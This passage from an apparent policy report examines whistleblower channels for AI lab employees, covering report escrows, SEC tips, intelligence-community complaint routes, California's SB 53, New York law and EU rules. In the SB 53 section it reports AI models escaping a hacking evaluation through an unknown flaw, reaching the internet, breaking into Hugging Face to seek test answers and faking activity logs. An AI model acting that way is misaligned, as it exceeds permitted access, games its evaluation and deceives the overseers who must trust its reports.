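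They also advised keeping the agent legally separate from the employer. A company that ran its own escrow might be tempted to read the disclosures. It could also be accused of ignoring a danger it knew about, which gives its lawyers a reason to oppose the escrow altogether.

### Sealed complaints as a model

The False Claims Act, under which Mary Cafasso sued General Dynamics, already provides something like a court-run escrow. A person who believes a company has defrauded the government files a complaint under seal and gives the Justice Department a written account of the evidence. The company doesn't receive the complaint for at least 60 days, and judges often extend this while the government investigates. If the case succeeds, the filer can receive up to 30% of the money recovered.

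This would suit an engineer whose company lied about test results to win a Pentagon contract, but it wouldn't help with a dangerous model that involved no false claim for government money. The seal is also temporary, and the complaint usually becomes public with the filer's name on it.

The Act also discourages people from waiting for others to join them, because only the first person to file can bring the case. Ayres and Unkovic noted that this seems to reward filing first, yet someone with thin evidence may still be afraid to sue alone, partly because courts have let companies countersue. An escrow could connect two such people so they could file together, but a third person might file while they waited and prevent both from bringing the case.

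For AI safety, the most useful feature to copy is the delay before the company learns of a report. A regulator could accept a sealed report from a single engineer and investigate under cover of a routine inspection. The regulator would get the facts immediately, but the engineer would have to be willing to be the first to report.

### Planted reports and other weak points

A manager who suspects that someone has deposited a report could ask a loyal employee to file a matching one. With a threshold of two, the planted report would release the real one. Arun and colleagues consider every escrow vulnerable to this. They would attach a verified identity to each report, so that the overseer could identify anyone who filed a false one, who could then be punished by law. But the loyal employee could file a plausible report and claim to have been mistaken. Ayres and Unkovic would send matched reports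 straight to the authorities rather than introduce the depositors to each other, but the manager might still infer from the inspectors' arrival that someone else had reported. A threshold of three would require two planted reports, but in the example with six witnesses it would cut the chance of a genuine release from 77% to 46%.

A planted report could discredit an honest one. An ally of the company could file a matching account with an invented detail, and the company could then prove the detail false and dismiss both reports as a hoax. The overseer should check each report separately against test records and never treat the number of reports as proof. This protects the investigation, but it may not protect the honest engineer's reputation if the story reaches the press first.

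Splitting reports among several agents reduces the danger from a corrupt or hacked one. If each of five agents independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, and opening a report takes any three of them, the risk of an early leak falls from 10% with one agent to about 0.9%. These figures are invented and assume the agents are independent, but five agents in one country might all receive the same court order. A report could also become impossible to open if three of the agents closed down. No arrangement of agents protects an employee who deposits a report from a work computer, because the employer may already have logged the visit, as Psst warns its visitors.

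A hazard that only one person sees will never produce a match. The agent could contact each unmatched depositor after, say, 30 days and offer a lawyer's help with reporting alone. Ayres and Unkovic similarly suggested warning depositors before the legal deadline for a claim expires. Some would then report, since writing the account may have made them more willing. The others would still have no one to report with, and might be worse off, because an overseer used to receiving matched reports might take a single one less seriously.

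Waiting is more dangerous at an AI company than in most workplaces. DeTomasi described matches that gained another survivor every couple of months, and a company could train and release a model in that time. Every lab escrow should therefore have a backstop, such as opening all reports about a model to a regulator a week before its launch. Depositors who fear immediate harm should go directly to an official. The backstop would expose some people whose reports had no match, so depositors must know about it in advance, which might deter a few of them. A backstop tied to launch would also miss any model that the company uses only internally.

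Long delays are unfair to the accused too, because a manager may have to answer a detailed old report from memory. Ayres and Unkovic would let potential defendants deposit their own accounts in escrow. A manager could record why she judged a test result harmless on the day she judged it, and the overseer could read both versions if the engineer's report were opened.

Finally, an escrow full of technical reports would attract spies. Copying files in bulk would also weaken a depositor's legal defence, as it did Cafasso's. The agent should accept only short text reports that, like the sample attestation, leave out source code and attack prompts. Strong encryption makes these rules harder to enforce, because an agent who can't read a report can't tell whether it contains instructions for defeating a model's safeguards. The overseer would have to open released reports on a secure system and remove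 such details before sharing them. If someone stole the reports and broke the encryption before then, a 300-word account would still do much less damage than a folder of test files.

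## Designated recipients in securities and intelligence law

An employee who fears immediate harm may not have time to wait for an escrow to open. If the law or her contract makes an official a designated recipient, she can report directly to that official while still owing confidentiality to everyone else. The official can read her full account and ask her questions without the information reaching competitors or newspapers. The rule that designates the recipient often also makes her report a protected disclosure, meaning that the law forbids retaliation for it or removes liability.

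US securities law and intelligence law have both designated recipients for employees' concerns long enough to show what can go wrong. An employee who suspects securities fraud can contact the SEC directly. An intelligence employee who wants to tell Congress about a secret abuse has to go through an inspector general (an internal watchdog) and then the head of US intelligence.

### A tip to the SEC

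Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act. Anyone can send the SEC a tip about a possible breach of securities law. An employee can stay anonymous and still qualify for an award if she files through a lawyer, who checks her identity, keeps her signed form and passes on the SEC's questions. She does not have to give the SEC her name until it is about to pay her. The SEC must keep confidential anything that could reasonably identify her, although it may have to give such information to a defendant in a public case.

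If an employee's tip to the SEC leads to penalties of more than $1 million, she receives 10% to 30% of the money collected. If the SEC collected an $18 million fine, she would receive $1.8 million to $5.4 million, at least as much as the equity Daniel Kokotajlo risked by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. But she receives nothing if the SEC collects nothing. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes one whistleblower who identified key witnesses and documents but received no payment because the SEC had collected nothing by the time of its final order.

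The award rules also favour people who report early and without prompting. The SEC reduced eight awards in fiscal year 2025 for unreasonable delay, so an engineer who left her report in escrow for a year might receive a smaller award. The agency also rejects claims from people who came forward only after certain authorities had asked them about the same subject. An engineer who first described a problem in a compulsory attestation might therefore get no award.

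Under the Dodd-Frank Act, an employer that retaliates against a whistleblower may have to reinstate her, pay double her lost wages and cover her legal fees. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that this protection applies only to people who have reported to the SEC. An engineer who is fired after reporting a suspected fraud only to her manager can't use this law, though the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect her if the company is publicly traded.

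Bullock and Arnold report that by mid-2025 the SEC's whistleblower programme had awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people. They take this as a sign that officials need insiders even in a heavily regulated industry. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, but two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. The most common subjects were market manipulation and fraudulent offerings. Only 11% concerned companies' disclosures and accounts, the category that would probably include a misleading claim about a model's safety.

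In fiscal 2025, the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and turned down 275. It had awarded $255 million the year before, according to the law firm Outten & Golden (2026), which also noted that the agency had cut its headcount by 17%. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided (Whistleblower Network News, *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*). Awards later recovered and more than doubled over the full year, according to Smoak (2026) in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. In August, Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, had found total payouts only slightly higher than in 2025, so the increase may reflect more awards rather than much more money.

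Future awards depend on how many cases the SEC brings, and that number is falling. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports 348 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2026, with about $1.1 billion in monetary relief. Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions* reports a 22% drop in one year. An employee weighing her career against a possible award has good reason to care about the number of cases, even though the SEC's leaders say they don't measure success by it.

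### Contracts that block a tip

A company could defeat the SEC's whistleblower programme by making its staff promise not to use it. SEC Rule 21F-17, quoted in Calitri's *SEC Continues to Elevate its Enforcement of Rule 21F-17(a)*, therefore forbids "any action to impede" people from contacting the SEC's staff about a possible violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to stop a tip, or threatening to enforce one, breaks the rule.

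The SEC first punished a company for the wording of its confidentiality agreements in 2015. KBR, an engineering firm, had made witnesses in some internal investigations sign a confidentiality statement. The SEC's *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015) explains that witnesses were warned they could be disciplined for discussing the matter without the legal department's permission. The SEC knew of nobody whom KBR had stopped from reporting, so the wording alone was enough to break the rule. KBR paid $130,000 and, according to Seyfarth, agreed to contact everyone who had signed since August 2011. It also changed the statement to say that staff could report to any government agency without asking the company first or telling it afterwards.

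Penalties have since grown. The investment firm D.E. Shaw paid $10 million in 2023, and JPMorgan's brokerage arm paid $18 million in January 2024. JPMorgan had asked hundreds of clients to sign confidential releases when it gave them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. According to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024), the releases let clients answer the SEC's questions but barred them from contacting the SEC themselves.

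That distinction matters at an AI company. If only nine engineers know about a failed test, no official will know to ask them about it, so permission to answer questions is of little use, and their contract has to let them contact officials first.

Rule 21F-17 covers only communication with the SEC about securities violations. A clause that stopped an engineer from warning another agency about a dangerous but lawful model would not violate the rule. KBR's revised wording is broader than the rule, and a lab could copy it voluntarily.

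### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

On 1 July 2024 the lawyer Stephen Kohn wrote to the SEC's chair on behalf of one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers, who had also filed a formal complaint. The letter became public on 13 July, after The Washington Post obtained it from a congressional source. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged violations in the company's employment agreements:

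- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves confidential.
- Staff had to give up the awards that Congress intended for whistleblowers.

OpenAI could dispute part of this, since the exit agreement that became public that May let signers give information to government agencies. But the complaint covered more than that agreement, and the JPMorgan case shows that a company can include an exception and still break the rule. An agreement that allows tips but takes away the award also removes much of the reason to send them.

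The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure agreement, to make the company tell past and current staff about their rights, and to fine it for each improper agreement. On 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had granted it. The answers would have shown whether the alleged consent rule had stopped anyone from disclosing information.

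The SEC does not appear to have taken public action over the agreements. It usually investigates in private, so outsiders can't tell whether it rejected the complaint, is still considering it, or decided that OpenAI had already fixed the problem by dropping its non-disparagement clause. The complaint drew a senator's attention to the contracts, but it has not produced a ruling that staff at other labs could rely on.

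### Misled investors and dangerous models

The SEC can consider a complaint about contracts that block tips because its own rule forbids them. It has much less to do with the dangers lab employees want to report. The SEC's *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown* describes the whistleblower programme as covering possible violations of federal securities law, which mostly means cheating or misleading investors.

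An engineer can report a company that falsely told investors its model had never evaded monitoring in tests. If the company told investors nothing, or warned them that its models sometimes evade monitoring, she may have no violation to report, even though the model is just as dangerous.

In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagined an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body. They thought it unclear whether existing law would have protected her. Dodd-Frank would have covered the warning only if she had connected it to something that OpenAI had told its investors or should have told them.

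The SEC can have jurisdiction over a lab that isn't publicly traded, because securities fraud law also covers private share sales. Rule 21F-17 applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up the right to whistleblower awards.

A stock market listing gives employees more to report. A listed company must publish regular accounts and describe the main risks to its business, and its executives must certify its reports. Any of these statements could be false. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, over quarterly reports in which it omitted a privacy flaw in its Google+ social network and said its risks had not materially changed. Hiding a safety failure could mislead investors in the same way if the failure was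 serious enough to affect the business. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud to a supervisor.

But a stock market listing may also lead a lab to publish broad warnings. If the company has already warned in its annual report that its models could cause catastrophic harm, an engineer will find it harder to argue that it misled anyone about that risk. Even if she succeeds, the SEC can fine the company and make it correct its statements, but cannot stop it from releasing the model.

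### The intelligence route to Congress

The abuses that intelligence staff want to report are often state secrets themselves. Congress's two intelligence committees are cleared to receive such material, but the Justice Department has long had constitutional doubts about laws that make junior officials give classified information to Congress. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 is a compromise that lets employees report to the committees, but only through their superiors.

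The current rules appear in PolicyRisk's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, a copy of the statute. They cover current and former employees of the intelligence agencies and of their contractors. The complaint must concern an "urgent concern", which means one of three things:

- A serious or flagrant problem, abuse, breach of law or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity. It must be a matter of national security and not a difference of opinion about policy.
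- A false statement to Congress about an important fact concerning an intelligence activity, or a deliberate failure to tell Congress about one.
- Retaliation, or a threat of it, for reporting an urgent concern.

The complaint then passes through several hands.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the complaint appears credible and send it to the Director of National Intelligence | Inspector General of the Intelligence Community | 14 days after the employee confirms that she wants to tell Congress |
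| Forward it to the two intelligence committees, with any comments | Director | 7 days |
| Tell the employee about each action taken | Inspector General | 3 days after the action |
| If the Inspector General does not find the complaint credible, tell the employee how to contact the committees securely | Director | None |
| Investigate | The committees, if they choose | None |

A credible complaint should therefore reach Congress within 21 days. An employee whose complaint fails the credibility test may still take it to the committees herself, but she must first notify the Director through the Inspector General, then obtain and follow the Director's security instructions. In the meantime, she may tell members of the committees only that she has complained, and when. As with a lapsed warrant canary, lawmakers learn that there is something to ask about but not what it is, though they have the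 authority to demand an answer, which a canary's readers lack.

### The Ukraine complaint

The best-known use of this route began on 12 August 2019, when an intelligence employee reported hearing from White House officials that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to help his re-election campaign. The Inspector General, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent, and sent it on 26 August to the acting Director, Joseph Maguire, who had seven days to forward it.

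He did not forward the complaint. His office asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the executive branch, whether he had to. *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019), the published version of the Office's answer, concluded that he did not. At that time, an urgent concern had to relate to an intelligence activity within the Director's "responsibility and authority". The Office reasoned that a president's diplomatic phone call was not such an activity and that the president was not a member of the intelligence community. It concluded that the complaint was therefore not an urgent concern and none of the deadlines applied.

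This was a defensible reading of the definition. Atkinson had argued that the Director was responsible for protecting elections against foreign interference, but that responsibility was only loosely connected to the phone call. The Office also noted that the complaint had gone to the Justice Department's criminal division, so someone would look at it. But the complaint mentioned the Attorney General, who ran the Justice Department, and the opinion let the executive branch decide whether Congress could read a complaint about the president.

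The route eventually worked because the committees knew the complaint existed. Atkinson told them about it on 9 September without describing its contents, and they publicly pressed to see it. They received it on 25 September, 30 days after Atkinson sent it to Maguire.

Congress changed the law in 2022. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the intelligence community*, which sets out a parallel procedure, record two amendments. An inspector general now has "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern, and the problem no longer has to involve classified information. The same changes apply to the main procedure, which also no longer requires the activity to fall under the Director. A Director could not now use a Justice Department opinion to overrule an inspector general's decision that a complaint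 is an urgent concern. But an urgent concern must still relate to an intelligence activity, so another inspector general might reject a complaint based on similar facts.

### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

The next well-known complaint stalled at a step that Congress had not fixed. In spring 2025, an intelligence employee complained about Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence. Bertrand (2026), in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*, reported allegations that someone had restricted a highly classified report for political purposes and that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department.

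On 4 June the acting Inspector General, Tamara Johnson, decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but she could not tell whether they were credible. On 9 June, after receiving new evidence, she found that the first allegation did not appear credible and that she still could not assess the second. Neither finding took away the employee's right to go to the committees. The employee had asked on 6 June for security instructions, which had to come from Gabbard.

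The instructions did not come, although Johnson's office asked for them at least once a month. Whistleblower Aid (2026), which represents the employee, repeated the request in November and February. On 2 February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the complaint existed. That week, about eight months after the employee's request, the Inspector General's office showed copies to the "Gang of Eight", the small group of congressional leaders who receive the most sensitive intelligence. On 24 February, the senior Democrats on the two committees wrote that the employee still had no instructions (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). They had seen a heavily redacted complaint, and Gabbard's office had refused them the underlying intelligence report, citing executive privilege.

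Gabbard denied wrongdoing. Newsday (2026) reported that her office blamed the delay on the complaint's many classified details and on a government shutdown. In December she told the new Inspector General, Christopher Fox, that she had been unaware of the outstanding request. Fox wrote that the intelligence behind the complaint was the most sensitive his office had ever received in such a case. He would probably not have called it an urgent concern, but PBS reported that he sent it on out of respect for his predecessor's decision. CBS News noted that Fox was a former aide to Gabbard.

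Congress wrote the direct route specifically for complaints that an inspector general does not find credible, so even if this complaint was weak, as it may well have been, that can't justify the delay. The sensitivity of the material is a better explanation, but it can hardly account for eight months, since Fox's office knew of a complaint in 2020 that someone had carried to Congress by hand. Even if every delay was innocent, the person whom the complaint concerned controlled the last step before Congress, and the law set her no deadline, as her own general counsel pointed out.

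The employee's lawyers threatened to sue, but they had little chance of forcing the issue in court because the statute exempts the Director's actions under this procedure from judicial review. They might have had to argue that the exemption does not cover a failure to act. They also said their client had learned of Johnson's second finding only in February 2026, although the law requires an inspector general to give notice within three days.

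### When AI work becomes classified

An engineer at an AI company can use this route without ever having worked for the government. Suppose her employer adapts a model to sort intercepted messages for the National Security Agency (NSA), and she discovers that the model invents sources. As an employee of an intelligence contractor, she can write without her company's permission to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, or to the Defense Department's inspector general, who handles complaints from NSA contractors under the parallel procedure.

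But she loses most of the other channels. She can't put the classified details in a tip to the SEC, an escrow deposit or a report to an outside assessor such as METR. She may not be able to tell her company's board either, because its directors may have no security clearance. A test result that was only a trade secret could become classified overnight, and a report that was lawful the day before could then be a crime.

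In late 2024, Congress changed the law so that someone who gives an inspector general classified information she was not cleared to hold does not break a non-disclosure agreement or secrecy law, as long as she follows the security procedures for making the report. This could help an engineer who came across classified information by accident or who had lost her clearance. It does not excuse taking classified files home.

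The hazard may also fall outside the inspector general's remit, which covers government programmes but not the companies that supply them. If the model invents sources in an NSA system, that concerns an intelligence activity. But if the engineer worries that the company's next model, trained partly for the government, might escape its controls, the inspector general could reasonably reply that this is the company's affair. Military work that isn't intelligence, such as the weapons targeting that Google's Pentagon contract allows, may not meet the definition of urgent concern either. A separate law protects most defence contractors' staff who tell an inspector general or Congress about a substantial and specific danger to public safety related to their contract, but it gives them no new right to disclose classified information.

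### Where named recipients fail

The two systems have different weaknesses, and each has safeguards that the designers of a channel for AI staff could borrow.

| Failure | Safeguard | Where it exists | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The definition excludes the danger | Accept reports of "a substantial and specific danger" to public health and safety | The Inspector General's ordinary complaints procedure | Nobody has to pass these complaints to Congress |
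| The gatekeeper is the subject of the complaint | Let the employee contact the overseer directly | SEC tips | The overseer has to sort good tips from bad ones itself |
| Complaints pile up | Set a deadline for each decision | The urgent concern procedure | The evidence may not arrive in time |
| The recipient does nothing | Tell the employee about each step, and let her tell lawmakers that she has complained | The urgent concern procedure | No court enforces the duty to tell her |
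| Someone reveals who complained | Let her file anonymously through a lawyer | SEC tips | Her employer may guess from the details |

Under the parallel procedure, an agency head with a conflict of interest must return the complaint to the inspector general, who sends it to the Director of National Intelligence. This would help if the complaint concerned the head of the NSA, but the agency head decides whether a conflict exists. The main procedure has no such rule for the Director. A better version would let the inspector general decide whether there is a conflict and would send a complaint about the Director straight to the committees.

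Gatekeepers also need protection from the people they investigate. Whistleblower Aid cites Washington Post reporting that Gabbard placed an adviser in the Inspector General's office in May 2025, while the complaint about her was pending. Her spokesperson said the adviser had found evidence of politicisation there. The next month, four senior Democrats sent a letter expressing "grave concern" about the office's independence (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Senior Congressional Intelligence & Defense Leaders Press DNI Gabbard Over Illegal Interference*, 2025). The president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before dismissing this Inspector General. That requirement may be a weak deterrent, since Trump has fired nearly 20 inspectors general across the government (Newhouse, *Who watches the watchdogs?*, 2026).

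Deadlines alone do not clear backlogs. Fox (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, told a House committee that his office had received 52 urgent concern complaints in five years and that he had found "systemic delays" in how it handled them. The office received only about ten of these complaints a year, but in one recent six-month period it also handled 1,177 new hotline contacts. In January 2026 Fox received a complaint about another agency's investigation and asked that agency's inspector general for records. The inspector general's office replied that it knew of no relevant documents, although it had begun its own review of the matter eight days earlier. On the fourteenth day Fox had to rule on the complaint without being confident that he had the evidence he needed.

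A deadline works better if missing it has an automatic consequence. Auditors already have such a rule for reporting a client's illegal acts to the SEC. A similar rule for intelligence staff could let the committees' own security officers give the instructions if the Director has not done so within seven days. For an AI company, the rule could let an employee take her report to a second named agency if the first has not replied within a fixed time. The second agency could still do nothing, but a single official could no longer block the report by ignoring it.

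Anonymity is the hardest safeguard to maintain, because each new reader of a complaint might reveal who wrote it. Kohn's clients stayed anonymous after their letter leaked from Congress because he had signed it for them. The Ukraine complainant had less protection. The law forbids an inspector general from identifying an employee without her consent, unless disclosure is unavoidable in an investigation or is made to prosecutors, but it doesn't bind politicians or newspapers, some of whom published a name within months. Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020. In April 2026, ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used By Congress To Impeach President Trump* (2026) accused him of promoting a false story. An engineer who reads that will wonder how the next Director might treat her complaint, and the inspector general handling it may wonder too.

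## Laws that name recipients for AI safety disclosures

Lawmakers have begun to write similar rules for AI companies. California's took effect on 1 January 2026. EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI, since 2 August 2026. New York protects lab staff through a general employment law, and several proposals are before Congress.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's section 740 | EU Whistleblower Directive | Federal bill (not yet law) |
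|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, individual contractors | The same, plus shareholders, volunteers, job applicants and others | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A breach of EU law in certain fields, including the AI Act | A violation of federal law, a security flaw, or a poor response to a substantial and specific danger |
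| Who may receive it | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, certain people at the company | A supervisor, then a public body | The company, a national authority or the EU's AI Office; the public as a last resort | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, certain people at the company |
| Contracts that forbid it | The company may not write or enforce them | The section does not say | They cannot waive the employee's rights | They cannot waive the employee's rights or force her into arbitration |
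| Remedy for retaliation | Court orders, legal fees and other state remedies | Reinstatement, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages | Compensation and interim relief under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It puts extra duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its whistleblower rules protect only a "covered employee", which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

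Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor or board member. San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) traces the narrower coverage to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, days before the final vote. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, said companies had worried about their trade secrets, and that protecting too many people would lead more of them to use the law unfairly. An engineer who runs a company's servers may therefore have no protection under SB 53 for reporting something a colleague on the safety team could safely report.

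A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be one of three kinds:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
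- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The Act protects reports of dangers that the company's activities "pose", as long as the employee has reasonable cause to believe in them. It uses past incidents to define whose job is covered, but San Francisco Public Press overstates the limit when it says the law mostly protects reports only after someone has been hurt. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is still high, and would exclude a model that seemed almost certain to help thieves take $100 million. The definition also leaves out risks from lawful federal government activity, which could exclude some military uses.

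A covered employee may report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. The list omits journalists, outside assessors and the state's Office of Emergency Services, although that office collects incident reports from companies and the public. The Attorney General may pass an employee's report to the legislature, the governor or other agencies, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security. Her report is exempt from California's public records law.

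SB 53 forbids a company to make or enforce any contract that stops a covered employee from making these reports. As with the SEC's Rule 21F-17, a company can violate the law through a contract's wording alone, even if it never sues anyone. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. They must send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company need not share it with that person.

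An employee who sues for retaliation must show that her report contributed to the company's decision to act against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the report. This burden is important because employers can usually offer another reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she denies. A court can order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues. In deciding whether to do so, it must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other staff.

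### When a broken promise becomes a violation

The parts of SB 53 that regulate companies may help more employees than its whistleblower rules do. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Only the Attorney General can sue over these rules, for up to $1 million per violation by a large developer.

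These duties give staff outside the safety team something to report. California's older whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency. SB 53 confirms that employees outside its own definition of "covered employee" can use that section to report breaches of SB 53. In 2025, a lab that skipped a promised test might have broken no law. Skipping it is now probably a violation if the promise is in the lab's framework, and any employee can report it.

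The change would also help in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical about the misdescribed cyberattack tests. An employee now has a violation to report if the false description concerns a catastrophic risk or the company's compliance with its framework, but still has none if the company says nothing false and has made no relevant commitment in its framework.

### SB 53 in 2026

In February, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made an early public allegation under the Act, accusing OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be embarrassing because the Act only requires a company to choose its own plan, follow it and be honest about it. The Attorney General's office said only that it was committed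 to enforcing state law.

The escape of OpenAI's models that summer exposed a larger weakness. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the company had switched off safety filters to measure how well its models could hack. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the only service connecting their test environment to the outside, moved between machines until they reached the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

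Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said the escape "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, which rules out most of the statutory definition. But the definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to test hacking, not deception, so the exemption may not apply. It is less clear whether the episode showed a large enough increase in catastrophic risk.

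The duty to report incidents applies in far fewer situations than the duty to follow the framework, so an employee could have had something to report even if OpenAI did not. An engineer who thought OpenAI had broken its framework could have told Attorney General Rob Bonta, who announced an investigation into the hack. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, attorneys general from several states also wrote to OpenAI, asking it to protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct. The letter put OpenAI on notice but gave its employees no new rights.

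Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that by late August OpenAI was asking the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. Ziosi (2026) also wrote in *Trust but Verify* that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

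It is also unclear how many employees have used it. The Attorney General must publish an anonymised summary of their reports every year, starting in 2027. A very low number in the first summary could mean that staff have little to report, do not know their rights or do not think the Act covers them.

### New York's older, broader law

New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version does not protect whistleblowers, though earlier drafts did, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York lab staff rely instead on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers every industry.

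AI lab employees in New York are in some ways better protected than those in California. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* covers current and former employees and individual contractors, whatever their job. They may report anything they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", without having to show that 50 people might die. They may report to many public bodies, including regulators, the police, courts, and members of Congress and their staff. The law also protects people who refuse to take part in the dangerous activity, so an engineer could decline to restart an unsafe test.

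Before going to a public body, the employee must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that the supervisor would conceal evidence or already knows and will not act. A supervisor who hears her concern first has time to restrict her access to the records. She may not find out whether an exception applied until a court rules on it.

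An employee who wins a retaliation claim can get her job back, lost pay and legal fees. If the retaliation was wilful or malicious, the court can add punitive damages. But section 740 does not expressly cancel a confidentiality agreement. If the company sued her for breach of contract, she would probably raise a public policy defence and might also claim that the lawsuit was itself retaliation. If her retaliation claim had no basis in law or fact, the court could make her pay the company's legal costs.

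### The European Union

EU member states must each put the Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, into national law. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the Directive's rules to people who report breaches of that Act. The Directive protects almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, unpaid trainees and former workers. It defines a breach as conduct that is unlawful or that defeats the purpose of the rules, so exploiting a loophole may count as a breach.

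Staff must still suspect a breach, not just a danger. But the AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", secure those models against attack and report serious incidents. An employee who sees a company neglect a serious danger will therefore often have a breach to report. To be protected, she needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that the Directive covers it, but she does not lose protection for an honest mistake.

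An employee may report inside the company or go straight to an authority. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Employees can use it anonymously in any official EU language, and the Office can send them questions through an encrypted inbox without learning who they are. Until 2 August 2026, they could not count on the EU Whistleblower Directive to protect reports about the AI Act. Someone who reported anonymously and whose employer later identifies them can also claim protection.

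The Directive goes further than the US laws by sometimes protecting disclosure to the public. An employee can go to a newspaper in any of these situations:

- She has reported to an authority, and it has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases.
- She reasonably believes the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
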